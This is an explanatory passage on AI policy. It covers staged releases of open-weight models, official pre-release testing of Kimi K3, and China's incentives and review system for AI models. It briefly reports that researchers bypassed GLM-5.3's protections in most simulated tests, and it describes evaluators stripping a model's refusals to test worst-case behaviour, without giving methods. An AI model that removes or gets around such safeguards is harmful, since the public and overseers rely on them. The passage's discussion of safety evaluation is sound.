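A developer can also release a model in steps, first as a hosted service and later as weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The delay of about two weeks gave vetted security companies a chance to find and repair flaws before everyone had the model. Anthropic's researchers later bypassed GLM-5.3's protections in most of their simulated tests, which suggests that a staged release is useful mainly for giving defenders time rather than for producing lasting safeguards.

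Kimi K3 is an example of how official testing could fit into the interval before a model's weights are released. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for releasing the weights. Meeting Remler's target would have left eight days. But neither body had the power to delay the release, and Moonshot AI had not said what result would change its plans.

Testing a hosted service also has limits, as the reduced set of tests on Kimi K3 showed. To measure the worst case, evaluators would need the weights so they could remove the model's refusals and test it again. A developer could share the weights confidentially, much as closed developers already share versions of their models with reduced safeguards. A Chinese company might not trust an American agency with an unreleased model, but it could use a tester in China or a third country and publish the results.

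A two-week delay does the developer little harm when open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, but the developer could lose customers if another open-weight developer releases a similar model first. An agreement among the leading developers to wait for the same period would remove much of that risk.

### China's own choice about open release

Chinese authorities have reasons both to encourage open release and to limit it. According to the House chairmen, the State Council, China's cabinet, has ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The chairmen quote researchers at a state academy who describe combining cheap technology exports with products that are hard to switch away from. But the chairmen also report that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models.

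China already has much of what it would need to review AI models before release. Remler describes a security assessment that developers of public-facing AI products must pass before launch, and regulators keep a central register of such products. The system serves largely as political control, but Tech Policy Press argues that the authorities could easily adapt it to restrict models for safety reasons. Some Chinese developers have also begun to discuss the dangers openly, as Z.ai did in the risk framework it helped to write.

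Hartford asked his readers to imagine China warning its citizens about an American model. Tech Policy Press reports that Chinese authorities have since done something similar, telling users to uninstall and avoid Anthropic's models because of security flaws that they said allowed American surveillance. Each government now has a reason to distrust the other's findings, which makes tests that outsiders can repeat more valuable to both.

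If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing their best weights, American businesses that had built products on Chinese models would lose access to future versions, as the House chairmen fear, and so would criminals. This would make dependence on Chinese suppliers more harmful but reduce the danger from open weights, so a government that treats the two as one problem would have no way to judge whether the decision was good or bad.
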